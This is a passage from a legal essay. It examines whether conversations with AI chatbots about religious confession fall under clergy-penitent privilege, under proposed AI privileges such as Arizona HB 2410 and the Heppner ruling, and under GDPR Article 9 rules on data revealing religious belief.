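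Confidentiality is also doubtful, since people at OpenAI may read some chats. An Idaho court held that a conversation with a hospital chaplain was not confidential because hospital staff could have walked in. In hospitals and jails, however, Texas courts require only that people keep the conversation as private as the place allows. A chatbot user could argue by analogy that he was alone, told nobody and had no way to keep the provider out. But Bartholomew found that after 2000, claims from settings like these succeeded only about one time in eight.

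### Confidants who are not clergy

*Cox v. Miller* is the nearest precedent for a confession to someone who holds no religious office. At the end of 1988 Paul Cox, very drunk, broke into his childhood home in Larchmont, New York, and stabbed to death the couple who lived there. The police had no suspect for four years. Cox later joined Alcoholics Anonymous (A.A.), whose twelve-step programme calls on members to make a moral inventory and admit their wrongs to God, to themselves and to another human being. He told at least seven fellow members about the killings. One of them went to the police, who matched his palm print to one from the house.

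A jury convicted him of manslaughter. In 2001 a federal district judge ordered his release but put the order on hold for an appeal. Federal courts had already treated A.A. as a religion when they stopped the government from forcing people to attend. The judge reasoned that New York therefore could not protect confessions to priests without also protecting those A.A. members make to one another, even though A.A. has no clergy.

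The appeals court reversed him the next year but did not decide whether A.A. members could count as clergy. It held that even if they could, Cox had not gone to them for spiritual guidance. He told a girlfriend while in tears, a former gang member because he might understand, and a prospective roommate because she ought to know before moving in. Sack concluded that Cox mostly wanted to unburden himself and find empathy, and perhaps some practical advice.

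Many people seek the same things from chatbots, so the ruling is unfavourable to most of them. The man who disclosed the theft would do better than Cox on this point because he asked about God's forgiveness. But the ruling leaves the question about clergy open, so it gives him no support there. He would also have to stretch the definition of clergy further than Cox did, since everyone Cox told was a person.

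### A chatbot that a church has endorsed

In *Virtual Confessions*, Dick (2024) concludes that clergy privilege could cover conversations with an AI system if a church has formally endorsed the system to fill a role that clergy traditionally carry out, and if the system does fill that role. He notes that most state statutes define clergy and protected communications broadly, and he reads the precedents as supporting a broad application. He says that some faith groups already use AI in this way and expects a court challenge. He also argues that the Constitution leaves legislators little room to control how churches use AI in ministry.

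His best support is that courts already defer to churches on who counts as a minister. Arizona uses the church's own rules to decide. Thirty-nine states cover religious practitioners or a "similar functionary" of a religious body. In 1881 an Indiana court refused to protect a conversation with a man who was a deacon and an elder, because his denomination did not regard him as a minister. Given that deference, a church might reasonably ask why its own rules couldn't make a chatbot a minister.

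The endorsed chatbot also passes some tests more easily than a human pastor. Many claims have failed because the pastor was also the penitent's relative, employer or friend, and it was unclear in which role the pastor heard the disclosure. A chatbot that the church built only to hear confessions would not raise that doubt. Formal endorsement would also help to show that the confession followed the church's own practice, as Arizona requires.

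The difficulty is whether a chatbot can be a "cleric". Rule 505 extends to an "individual" whom the speaker mistakes for clergy, which suggests that its drafters had people in mind throughout. Alabama limits the term to a person who devotes a substantial part of their time to religious service as a vocation. Beene also refers to the "individual" who receives the confession. None of these drafters was thinking about software, so their wording is weak evidence that they meant to exclude it. But courts read privileges narrowly, because privileges keep relevant evidence from judges and juries, and a narrow reading limits "cleric" to human beings.

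The reasons for the privilege only partly help Dick. The judges in 1813 wanted to spare Kohlmann a choice between two oaths, but a chatbot has taken no oath, and a provider that hands over a log does not face excommunication. The reason courts cite most is that people would not confide in clergy without legal protection. That could apply to any listener, but people already confess to chatbots without a privilege. Bartholomew also describes the view of Edward Imwinkelried, an evidence law scholar, who thinks believers would confess anyway and defends privileges because they protect personal autonomy. His reasoning fits a chatbot well, but it fits a general chatbot just as well as one endorsed by a church, so it gives Dick no reason to put special weight on the endorsement.

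Dick could also argue for equal treatment. A statute limited to human clergy would apply to every faith but burden only the churches that use machines. The Arizona justices refused to limit the privilege to ordained clergy partly because that would favour churches that ordain. A church with an AI confessor could make a similar argument, although a court might answer that choosing software is different from having a tradition without ordination.

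Few existing tools would meet his conditions. Justin Lester's chatbot does not hear confessions, and the parish in Lucerne did not intend its installation to hear them. Catholic teaching reserves absolution for priests, so the test case would have to come from a church whose teaching allows software to fill this role.

Even that church would have to prove confidentiality. A custom GPT would make that hard, because a pastor's promise of secrecy does not bind OpenAI. A church that ran the model on its own equipment and kept the logs private would have a much stronger claim. Dick suggests that churches that don't want the privilege can exclude it in their terms of use. The Christian Legal Society similarly advises human clergy to tell people before a pastoral conversation whether it will stay secret. Both approaches can inform people before they confess, though some may not read the terms of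 use.

### A priest's notes in an AI tool

Now suppose the man confesses to a priest, who later types notes into an AI tool, perhaps to plan what to say at their next meeting. The confession satisfies every element of the privilege, so the question is whether the notes keep that protection once the AI provider has them.

If this was a sacramental confession, giving a company notes that identify the penitent seems incompatible with the priest's duty never to reveal what he heard, even before any court becomes involved.

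The legal answer depends partly on what the provider does with the notes. Under Rule 505, a communication stays confidential if the only others present are there to further its purpose. The Christian Legal Society lists interpreters, stenographers and secretaries among those whose presence does not defeat the privilege, at least in some states, but courts in New Hampshire and North Carolina found no privilege where the pastor's wife had been in the room. A tool that only stores and formats notes for the priest resembles a secretary. A provider that also trains AI models on the notes has a purpose of its own, which makes it more like a third party whose presence can defeat the privilege.

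Courts have said little about clergy and electronic messages, and the most helpful ruling concerns lawyers. In *Gollersrud v. LPMC* (2023), the Oregon Supreme Court held that a man who emailed his lawyers through his employer's system did not by doing so destroy confidentiality, and that leaving the emails there when he quit did not amount to actually disclosing them. Church Law & Tax's *How Clergy-Penitent Privilege Applies to Email and Digital Conversations* argues that the same analysis should apply to clergy, which is plausible but untested. On that approach, merely storing the notes on a provider's server would not defeat the claim, though an employee reading them would be closer to an actual disclosure.

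In the ruling that did involve clergy, *Doe v. Orchard Lake School* (2022), an investigator for a Catholic archdiocese had emailed the archbishop about a priest accused of sexual harassment and asked for spiritual guidance on how to proceed. A federal court in Michigan found that the privilege did not apply because the email was really about an employment matter, not because the investigator had used email.

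A religious setting does not automatically protect a document. *Priest Privilege Can't Cloak Info In NY Child Sex Abuse Case* (Daley, 2025) reports that a New York appeals court rejected a claim of clergy privilege over a Brooklyn priest's psychological treatment reports, which a facility had sent to his bishop. The court gave access to a man who says the priest abused him as a child. A New Jersey court held that a man could not reasonably have expected a letter he wrote to his pastor to stay confidential, because he had left it in an unsealed folder in a filing cabinet in his abandoned house.

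In most states the privilege belongs to the person who confessed, so he should not lose it because of the software his priest chose for keeping notes. But some states let the minister waive it as well, and Louisiana's highest court once refused protection to a man who had not objected when his minister called another pastor for help. That man knew about the call, whereas a penitent may never learn that his priest's notes exist, and so may not be able to object in time.

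### Outside the courtroom

Even if a court accepted Dick's whole argument, the privilege would apply only when someone sought the conversation as evidence. Clergy also have a wider duty of confidentiality, but Church Law & Tax's *“Privileged” v. “Confidential” Communications in Church* notes that this duty is mostly ethical and that few clergy have faced legal liability for breaking it.

The privilege offers little elsewhere, as *Lightman v. Flaum* (2001) shows. A woman sued her rabbis for disclosing what she had told them, arguing that the privilege statute gave them a duty to her. New York's highest court rejected her claim for damages because deciding it would have required a court to determine the correct religious rules on when a rabbi may speak, which the Constitution does not allow.

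The privilege restricts a provider even less, because a provider does not give evidence when it trains a model on a confession, tests a model with it or scans it for signs of danger. Even if the man won his case and kept the log from his former colleague's lawyer, an engineer could still replay his confession to see how a newer model would answer it.

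## Should the law create a privilege for conversations with AI?

Clergy privilege does not protect the man's confession, but legislators could protect it by creating a new rule of evidence. This rule, usually called an AI privilege, would keep some conversations with AI systems out of court. Its best-known supporter is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, by the law professors Roth and Wexler, quotes his June 2025 post saying that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor".

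Altman gave his reasons a month later on Theo Von's podcast. He said people, especially young people, use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach. He called it "very screwed up" that OpenAI could have to hand over those conversations in a lawsuit, when the law would protect the same disclosures to a therapist, Quartz reported.

That September, Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that OpenAI was asking policymakers to give conversations with AI the same level of protection as medical and legal conversations. Automated systems would still look for serious misuse, and the most critical cases, such as threats to someone's life, might go to a human reviewer. He compared these exceptions to those in other privileges, but a privilege governs what a court may hear, and Altman was describing what OpenAI itself may read.

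OpenAI would also benefit from a privilege. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* reports that a court ordered the company to produce millions of de-identified conversations in the lawsuit brought by *The New York Times*. A privilege would have given OpenAI another reason to refuse. Altman may still be right about his users, whose interests coincide with his company's here.

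### Gilman's proposal

Nils Gilman, a historian, developed the idea further in a *New York Times* essay, which appears in full in DT Next's *Chatbot confessions*. His "AI interaction privilege" would cover conversations in which a person seeks counsel or works through emotions. Users could mark a session as protected in the app's settings, or claim the privilege later if the context supported it. Gilman's main argument is that people censor themselves without an assurance of privacy, and that many of those who confide in chatbots have no safe or affordable person to tell. He adds that new privileges can still be created, since the US Supreme Court recognised one for psychotherapy only in 1996.

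Gilman would make two exceptions. A court could obtain conversations in which someone used AI to plan or carry out a crime. And a company would have to disclose a conversation if it reasonably believed that the user posed an immediate danger to anyone, much as therapists must warn of threats. Gilman applies these rules to Jonathan Rinderknecht, whom prosecutors accuse of starting the fire that became the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. Gilman would not protect a question Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT about cigarettes and fires, because it was much like a web search, but he would protect Rinderknecht's remark about having burned a Bible, because it was neither a plan nor a threat.

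The exceptions fit two of the three invented messages badly. Gilman extends the duty to disclose to a user who "has already caused harm", which includes the man who stole from the shop, since a colleague lost a job over it. Read literally, the rule would require OpenAI to report him, and a privilege for confessions would not protect serious ones. Gilman probably does not intend this, given what he says about the Bible, but a court would have to apply the words. Refusing an order can be an offence under military law, so a prosecutor could describe the soldier's message as planning a crime. The convert's question raises neither difficulty, but she is hiding from her mother, whom a rule of evidence does not bind.

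### Robbins's case against

Ira Robbins, a law professor at American University, rejects even the narrow versions of the privilege in *Against an AI Privilege*. He starts from the Supreme Court's position that the public has a right to everyone's evidence, so each privilege needs a special justification. He finds four elements in the privileges courts already recognise, and thinks conversations with AI lack all of them.

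Conversations with a chatbot lack a trusting human relationship. A chatbot takes no oath, cannot be punished and, unlike a lawyer or therapist, has no licence to lose. The law protects relationships rather than functions, so doing some of a therapist's work is not enough to create a privilege. Robbins observes that a calculator does an accountant's sums, yet nobody proposes a calculator privilege. This describes existing law well but is a less persuasive reason never to change it, since many people who confide in a chatbot at night do so because they have no trusting human relationship to turn to.

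The listener also has no enforceable duty of secrecy. Priests and lawyers are bound by rules they did not write, whereas an AI provider makes promises in terms of service that it can revise. This objection is easier to meet because a legislature could impose the duty by statute, as Robbins wants.

Another difficulty is that one person may ask a chatbot for a recipe, a tax rule and forgiveness in the same evening, whereas the lawyer's privilege covers requests for legal advice, not everything a client says. Robbins doubts that courts could sort such conversations afterwards at the scale of the internet. He expects special settings such as a "therapy mode" to lead people to label conversations strategically, passing damaging material through a chatbot to claim secrecy for it. Gilman's protected sessions are such a setting, and he does not explain how he would prevent this misuse.

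Robbins also says nobody has shown that a privilege for AI conversations is necessary, and that users already tell sensitive things to services without one. When the Supreme Court recognised the psychotherapy privilege in *Jaffee v. Redmond*, nearly every state already had one and clinicians agreed that treatment depended on confidentiality. But the Court refused to protect universities' peer reviews, which had no comparable record.

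He also worries that a privilege would mostly protect companies. Regulators need to see how models behave with real users, and a blanket privilege would prevent that. Providers could advertise a "confidential therapist" without building the safeguards the phrase implies. If the privilege belonged to the user, as clergy privilege belongs to the penitent in most states, someone who wanted to sue a provider could waive it and produce the chat. But a regulator looking into thousands of strangers' chats could hardly get a waiver from each of them, so the objection still applies to regulators.

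Robbins proposes confidentiality by statute instead of a privilege. Providers would keep sensitive conversations for a short time by default and train on them only if the user opted in. Independent auditors would check compliance, and users would have enforceable remedies. If someone sought a conversation for a lawsuit, a judge could read it in private, black out parts or limit who saw it. Emergency disclosures would also need judicial oversight.

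For the man in the theft example, this might work better than a privilege he has to prove, because the log might no longer exist by the time his former colleague sued. If it did exist, the judge could still order him to hand it over. Robbins's examples of conversations that deserve such a statute are mental-health self-help, crisis support and help after sexual assault, but not confession. He argues that clergy privilege presumes a religious vocation, which a chatbot lacks.

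### *Heppner* and its critics

Three months after Robbins published his essay, the federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) quoted it in *United States v. Heppner*, a ruling on whether a defendant's exchanges with Claude were privileged. Prosecutors accuse the defendant, an executive named Bradley Heppner, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Heppner knew he was the target of an investigation when he used Claude, without any suggestion from his lawyers, to prepare reports on how he might defend himself. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when they searched his home. His lawyers claimed the documents were privileged because he had used information they gave him and had meant to discuss the results with them.

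Rakoff believed that no American court had yet decided the question. He held that the exchanges lacked at least two, and perhaps all three, elements of attorney-client privilege.

Rakoff thought the fact that Claude is not a lawyer was sufficient on its own to defeat the claim of privilege. He quoted Robbins on the need for "a trusting human relationship", which he thought could not exist between a user and Claude. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's answers, trained on this data, and might disclose it to third parties, including government regulators. He considered it a closer call whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice in the relevant sense, but concluded that he had not. Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice. Rakoff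 added that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent.

He also rejected a claim under the work-product doctrine, which keeps the other side from obtaining material prepared for litigation. The lawyers had neither written nor requested the documents, and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy.

The first two grounds would damage a claim of clergy privilege over a chat with ChatGPT just as much. The confidentiality ground has the widest reach, because it makes a provider's routine reuse of chats a reason to deny users any privilege that depends on secrecy. It may also rest on a mistake about training. Rakoff cited Anthropic's February 2025 policy, but the Stanford comparison of privacy policies found that Anthropic then trained only on chats from users who had opted in. If Heppner had not opted in, and wrote before the company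 changed its terms that autumn, Anthropic probably never trained on his exchanges. The clause on disclosure would still have counted against him.

Roth and Wexler, writing in the *Stanford Law Review*'s online edition, think Rakoff got the law wrong. Attorney-client privilege already covers some conversations with people who are not lawyers, such as interpreters and accountants, if those conversations are "necessary, or at least highly useful" for getting legal help. The client may choose these people without being told to. Roth and Wexler would apply the same test to chatbots, since someone with an overworked public defender might need one to put the facts in order before a short meeting. They also think training AI on these conversations should not destroy confidentiality, because the law requires clients to take reasonable care, not to keep a secret perfectly safe. For work product, they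 rely on the text of the federal rules, which cover documents that the parties themselves prepare.

In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) worry that, on their reading of the ruling, a defendant who uses an AI translator to talk to a lawyer could lose attorney-client privilege. They concede that Heppner might have lost anyway, since he may not have needed Claude to get legal services.

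This criticism helps people who have lawyers much more than people who confess. Roth and Wexler imagine a client who tells his lawyer that he robbed a bank and then writes the same thing in his diary. Only the conversation with the lawyer is privileged. Similarly, if the man confessed the robbery to a priest and repeated it to ChatGPT, the second confession could be used as evidence. He might argue under their necessity test that he needed the chatbot to help him find the words before he went to confession. But if he could type his confession to a chatbot, he could presumably have made it to a priest without that help.

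### The rulings that went the other way

Some courts have protected AI chats, mostly as work product. On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a federal court in Michigan reached what the New York City Bar Association calls a seemingly opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which involved a litigant without a lawyer.

Texas followed in June, in a dispute between two automotive companies. One side had withheld its ChatGPT conversations, and Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court read them privately. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports his ruling of 3 June that conversations a non-lawyer prepared in anticipation of litigation can qualify as work product. According to the law firm Jones Walker, he also held that using ChatGPT did not waive the protection. On 4 June, a New York state judge, Rhonda Fischer, quashed a subpoena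 for a litigant's entire ChatGPT account.

Dorfman and Rakoff disagree less than they seem to. Dorfman's ruling concerned work product under Texas procedural rules in a civil case, while Rakoff's three grounds concerned attorney-client privilege in a federal prosecution. They do differ on whether a person's own preparations for a lawsuit deserve protection if no lawyer asked for them.

Neither view would protect the man's confession, because he was not preparing for a lawsuit when he typed it. If he now asks ChatGPT how to answer his colleague's claim, a Texas court might well protect that conversation, even though his earlier confession could be used as evidence.

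### Arizona's House Bill 2410

Arizona came closest to settling the question by legislation. The Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) has one operative sentence, which would make a conversation with an AI privileged whenever the user could have claimed a privilege "had the person sought the advice from a human professional".

Its main sponsor, the Republican representative and lawyer Alexander Kolodin, argued that people get good medical and legal advice only if they can be frank, including about things they have done wrong. *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can't keep pace* (Sievers, 2026) reports that he wanted courts to develop the details because AI changes too fast for a part-time legislature. He told the committee hearing that without protection, conversations with AI were an "open book" to anyone who might sue, according to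 AZ AI Agenda's *The AI committee keeps its cool*.

The bill does not define artificial intelligence or a human professional. It also has no exceptions of its own, so any exceptions would have come from the privileges it borrowed. The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026) lists the privileges for lawyers, doctors, clergy and behavioural health professionals. The behavioural health privilege does not apply when a client's condition indicates a clear and imminent danger to the client or others, and a court would presumably have applied the same limit to a chatbot used as a therapist.

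The bill would have been hard to apply to the clergy privilege. A judge would have had to treat the chatbot as a human professional, but the bill does not say which kind. The man's question about whether God forgives his theft would probably be a confession if he had asked a priest, but not if he had asked a doctor. It is also unclear whether a penitent seeks "advice". Treating the chatbot as a priest would not protect the convert, because Arizona's clergy statute covers only confessions. The soldier might have a stronger claim if he said that he would otherwise have gone to a lawyer or a counsellor.

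The bill would have removed Rakoff's first ground, at least in Arizona's own courts, by treating the user as if they had spoken to a professional. Its effect on his second ground is less clear. A judge could assume the conversation was confidential, as it would be with a priest, or could read the provider's actual privacy policy and conclude that it was not. The bill also placed no duty on providers, so it would have created the secrecy without safeguards that Robbins warns about.

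A House committee approved the bill 6–0 on 12 February 2026, and the full House passed it 53–4 on 23 February, with three members not voting. The Senate Judiciary Committee held it on 11 March without a vote, and the legislation-tracking website BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as dead from 14 June.

*US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a proposal by some members of Congress to ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems. This is closer to Robbins's idea than to Kolodin's because it restricts what companies do with the data and does not change the rules of evidence.

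### Do people confide less without legal secrecy?

Altman wants privacy partly for its own sake, but Gilman and Kolodin base their case on the claim that people hold back when the law does not protect what they say. *Chatbot, The Snitch* (2025), a reply to Gilman on the legal blog Simple Justice, calls this claim optimistic and theoretical, arguing that people talk freely even without a privilege.

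Heppner, for example, typed his defence strategy into Claude after receiving a grand jury subpoena, when he had good reason to be careful. Von, on the other hand, told Altman that he does not talk to ChatGPT much because of the privacy problem. Two cases are weak evidence of how much privacy concerns affect what people tell AI systems.

The surveys described earlier add only a little. Some of the people whom Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues surveyed avoided chatbots because they worried about sensitive data, but they could have been worried about hackers, advertisers or relatives as easily as about courts, and the survey did not vary their legal protection. Zhang and colleagues' interviews suggest a further problem for Gilman. Most of the people they interviewed did not know that they could opt out of training. Such people are unlikely to know their state's law of evidence, and a rule they have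 never heard of cannot make them more candid.

Successful claims of clergy privilege fell after 2000, which should have made people more reluctant to confess if they were following the case law. Bartholomew's figures can't show whether this happened, because they come from court opinions, which don't include people who decided not to confess. Chat logs have the same gap because they omit what people decided not to type.

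Researchers could get better evidence from an experiment that told a random half of users that a court might obtain the conversation, told the other half that the law prevented this, and compared what the two groups disclosed. This would still measure only the effect of a clear notice, which few users see in practice. Evidence that people avoid sensitive subjects when they think the government is watching would not show how a privilege affects disclosure, because a privilege limits what a court can use but does not stop surveillance.

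So Robbins is right that the need for a privilege is unproved, though the lack of evidence does not show that people are as frank as they would like to be. A privilege can also be justified on grounds other than changing behaviour. Roth and Wexler describe a theory that attorney-client privilege preserves a person's dignity by giving them at least one listener on their side. This is an attractive reason to protect a confession, but it is harder to apply to a company that may train its AI on the confession.

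### What a privilege would leave alone

Like clergy privilege, an AI privilege would apply only to giving evidence, so it would not restrict training, evaluation or safety monitoring. Altman's version explicitly keeps safety monitoring. Gilman's would probably require more of it, because a company can't form a reasonable belief that a user is dangerous without checking what users write.

Robbins's statute would do more. Opt-in consent would restrict training on sensitive chats, and short retention would leave engineers fewer chats to replay. The statute might not restrict studies of how people use chatbots, since Robbins cites research on de-identified and aggregated data as proof that privacy can be protected. OpenAI could continue counting requests by religion much as before.

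Technical design could restrict all three uses without any new rule of evidence. Some systems process a conversation in an isolated environment, so that the provider never sees or keeps a readable copy. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that a provider generally can't be made to hand over what it can't access. The provider also can't easily train on the conversation, replay it or have staff review it. Altman has said that OpenAI is developing security features to keep data private even from its own employees, though he would keep automated monitoring. Isolated processing doesn't protect the copy on the user's own device, which is the one the convert's mother is most likely to find.

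## What do data protection laws require when a chat reveals religious belief?

Unlike a privilege, data protection law applies as soon as the convert sends her message. If she lives in the European Union, the relevant law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 9 forbids organisations to process data revealing religious belief unless one of ten exceptions applies, and few of them fit what a provider does with her question.

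### When a message reveals a belief

The ban covers religious and philosophical beliefs, along with health, ethnic origin, political opinions, sex life and several other matters. Processing means nearly anything an organisation can do with data, including storing it. The convert never names her faith, so her protection depends on how far the ban covers beliefs that a reader has to infer.

The EU's Court of Justice read Article 9 of the GDPR broadly in August 2022, in a Lithuanian case (C-184/20). Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission put the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A reader can usually deduce someone's sexual orientation from that name, and the court held that this was enough to bring the data under Article 9. Two years later, in a dispute between German pharmacists (C-21/23),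 it accepted that the deduction need not be certain, so someone who orders medicine online reveals health data even though the medicine may be for somebody else.

The convert's message, "I converted in the spring", easily meets this standard because it reveals that she holds a religious belief, even though it doesn't name the religion. A question about when a fast ends is harder to classify on its own, since a dinner guest or a journalist might ask it. The Court has not said how weak an inference can be before Article 9 stops applying.

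Article 9 of the GDPR can apply even if a provider never sought to learn a user's religion. *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), decided in July 2023, concerned a German competition authority's order forbidding Meta to combine people's Facebook data with records of their visits to other websites and apps without their consent. The EU Court of Justice held that Article 9 applies when such records reveal a sensitive fact, whether or not the fact is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it. OpenAI's promise not to process sensitive data to infer characteristics therefore has more legal effect in California than in Europe.

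Under the same judgment, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. A chat log is often such a set, for example when it contains questions about prayer, a recipe and a tax form.

The man who stole from the shop asks whether God forgives him, which suggests a religious belief. His theft may come under Article 10, which allows data about criminal convictions and offences to be processed only under the control of a public authority or when a law authorises it. It is unclear whether Article 10 covers an offence that nobody has reported.

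The soldier's case is the least certain of the three. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, has required philosophical convictions to reach a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance. A lifelong pacifist would meet that test. A soldier who thinks one order is wrong might not, although his disclosure of conscience is as serious as the other two.

### Why an exception is not enough

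A provider needs both an exception under Article 9 and a lawful basis under Article 6, which applies to all personal data. The six lawful bases are consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the "legitimate interests" of the company or others, if the person's interests do not outweigh them. In December 2023, the Court of Justice confirmed in a German case about health data (C-667/21) that an organisation must satisfy both articles.

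Under the GDPR, a company that uses data revealing someone's religious belief needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception to the ban in Article 9. If a convert posted pictures of her conversion ceremony for anyone to see, the ban would no longer apply to them, but a company would still need a legal basis to use them, and she could still object. Most of the trouble for chatbots arises because providers prefer to rely on contract and legitimate interests, which are legal bases under Article 6 but not exceptions under Article 9.

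Five of its exceptions could plausibly matter here:

- Explicit consent requires the person to agree, in express terms, to a specified purpose. The person must be free to refuse and able to withdraw later.
- A person may have "manifestly made public" the information. In the Meta case the Court required a deliberate choice, made with full knowledge, to open the data to an unlimited number of people.
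- An organisation may process what it needs to bring or defend a legal claim.
- Substantial public interest counts only if EU or national law provides for it, so a company cannot declare its own.
- Research and statistics also need a basis in EU or national law, with safeguards for the people concerned.

### The convert's message, use by use

When a user asks a question that reveals her religion, the provider can rely on its contract with her under Article 6 of the GDPR, since she asked for an answer. Under Article 9, explicit consent seems to be the only available basis. She typed the question willingly, but she did not say how the provider could handle it. Accepting the general terms of service does not count as explicit consent either, because those terms cover everything at once. A provider could ask each new user for a separate statement that it may handle religious and other sensitive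 matters in order to reply.

On a lenient reading, asking a chatbot about your own fast counts as explicit consent. This fits what people want, but under it the word "explicit" would add very little, because ordinary consent already requires a clear affirmative act. The strict reading is awkward too, because a chatbot without a separate consent step would break the law whenever a European asked it how to pray.

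Training is harder to justify on either reading. A provider may have a legitimate interest in improving its model, though in the Meta case the Court doubted that a social network's wish to improve its product could outweigh its users' interests. Even if the argument succeeded, it would satisfy only Article 6. Article 9 requires the provider to get explicit consent, and a setting that is on by default is not consent of any kind. The Court ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent (C-673/17). The convert also could not learn from a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone" that it covers what she writes about her religion.

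No other exception permits training on her question. She has not made the chat public, and even if she had created a link to show a friend, she would not have knowingly opened it to everyone. The legal-claims exception lets a provider preserve a chat for a lawsuit but not train on it. A provider that trains on her question by default therefore appears to break Article 9 unless it first removes what reveals her belief. If she consented and later withdrew her consent, the training done before then would stay lawful.

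Of the two evaluation practices described earlier, counting requests by religion is a statistical purpose, which some national laws allow. Germany's data protection act permits research and statistics on special-category data without consent where the organisation's interests substantially outweigh the person's. A company would have to check each country's law and show that it needed the religious data rather than, say, a count of all requests about beliefs. Replaying her conversation to a new model is much closer to product testing than to statistics. It would probably need explicit consent, and few people would think to let an engineer use what they had confided to compare two answers.

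For safety monitoring, providers can usually rely on their legitimate interest in preventing harm, or on a legal duty where one exists, as their lawful basis. The Article 9 exception that fits best is substantial public interest, but it applies only if a law provides for it. The UK, which kept nearly the same text after leaving the EU, has a list of qualifying purposes in law that includes preventing unlawful acts and safeguarding children and adults at risk. Where a country has no equivalent, a provider has to rely on explicit consent, which a dangerous user can refuse or withdraw.

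The exception for a person's vital interests applies only when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. It would not cover processing by a classifier that mistook the convert's fast for an eating disorder, because the convert is an adult who could have been asked for consent.

Article 9 also lets a church or other religious non-profit process data about its members, former members and regular contacts for its own legitimate activities, if it does not disclose the data outside the organisation without their consent. A parish that ran a chatbot on its own computers might rely on this exemption. It fits poorly when parishioners open a custom GPT through their personal accounts, because their messages go to OpenAI.

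### A neighbour who never agreed

Suppose the convert writes again: "Daniel in flat 4 keeps the same fast. Would it be odd to ask if I could eat with him in the evenings?" She has revealed Daniel's religion, his first name and where he lives, and any consent she gave covers only her own data.

She herself has probably broken no rule, because the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity. A case about Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland (C-25/17), decided in July 2018 under the GDPR's predecessor, set the limits of that exemption. Members going door to door took notes on the people they met, without those people's knowledge, as a memory aid for later visits. The notes included names, addresses, family circumstances and religious beliefs. The Court held that this was not household activity, because preaching reaches outside the private sphere and the members passed at least some of the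 data to their congregations.

The Court also held the religious community jointly responsible with its members, even if it never saw their notes, because it organised and encouraged the preaching. The same reasoning could apply to churches that ask volunteers to record pastoral visits in an AI tool. The convert's situation is different because she wants private advice about a meal.

The household exemption does not cover OpenAI or any other provider. In the Meta case, the Court said that the ban applies whether the sensitive fact concerns the user or someone else. Daniel has not consented, and fasting where a neighbour notices does not make his religion public in the required sense. On a literal reading, a provider may not even store the sentence. It should also tell Daniel that it holds data about him, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and it normally has no way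 to reach him.

One argument for limiting the ban on processing sensitive data starts from a 2019 EU Court of Justice ruling on search engines, C-136/17. The Court accepted that Google could not check every page in advance for such data, and it applied the ban within the limits of what a search engine can do, after a request from the person concerned. In May 2025 a higher regional court in Cologne used similar reasoning when it declined, in summary proceedings, to stop Meta training AI on adults' public posts. It thought the ban took effect for other people mentioned in those posts once they asked for removal.

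The argument has some force, since no company can run a chatbot if every mention of a colleague's Christmas party is unlawful. But accepting it leaves Daniel poorly protected. Someone named on a public page can at least find the page and complain, whereas Daniel cannot search the convert's chat log and so will never make the request.

### Taking the names out

A provider might replace the convert's account details with a code before passing her chats to a testing contractor. Lawyers call this pseudonymisation, because somebody still holds the key that links the code to her.

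The leading case, *EDPS v. SRB* (C-413/23 P), arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors and sent some to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. They may fall outside the law for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people who wrote the comments. They remained personal data for the Board, which held the key. The Board's duty to tell those people who would receive their comments depended on whether the Board could identify them, not on whether Deloitte could.

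The provider therefore remains bound by Article 9 for as long as it can link the code to the account. The contractor might not be bound, but only if the text of the chats doesn't identify anyone. Replacing an account number with a code leaves details such as "Daniel in flat 4" in the text.

### What regulators have said about AI training

Europe's national privacy regulators coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which set up a ChatGPT taskforce in April 2023 after Italy's regulator temporarily blocked the service. In its May 2024 report, the taskforce warned that information taken from the web is not "manifestly made public" merely because anyone can open the page. The person must have intended to make it public and shown this by a clear act. The taskforce suggested using filters and deleting sensitive data before training.

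The taskforce wanted providers to inform users clearly and demonstrably that their chats may be used for training. It also said providers should not shift the risk onto users through a clause making them responsible for their inputs. A company that opens a chatbot to the public should expect people to enter personal data. The standard advice not to type anything sensitive may be good, but it does not discharge the provider's own duties.

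In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted Opinion 28/2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator. The Board accepted that legitimate interests can justify developing and running an AI model if the company passes a three-step test. The company must identify a lawful and real interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue it, and weigh the interest against people's rights. In weighing them, it must consider what people could reasonably expect and any protective measures, such as masking data or offering an unconditional opt-out.

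The opinion also treats a trained model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, or obtaining that data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. If a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator could order the company to erase the data or, in serious cases, the model.

The opinion explicitly left special-category data out of its analysis, apart from restating the ban on processing it and quoting the Meta ruling on datasets that mix sensitive and non-sensitive data. The regulators' fullest statement on AI training therefore explains how to meet Article 6 but not how Article 9, the convert's main protection, applies.

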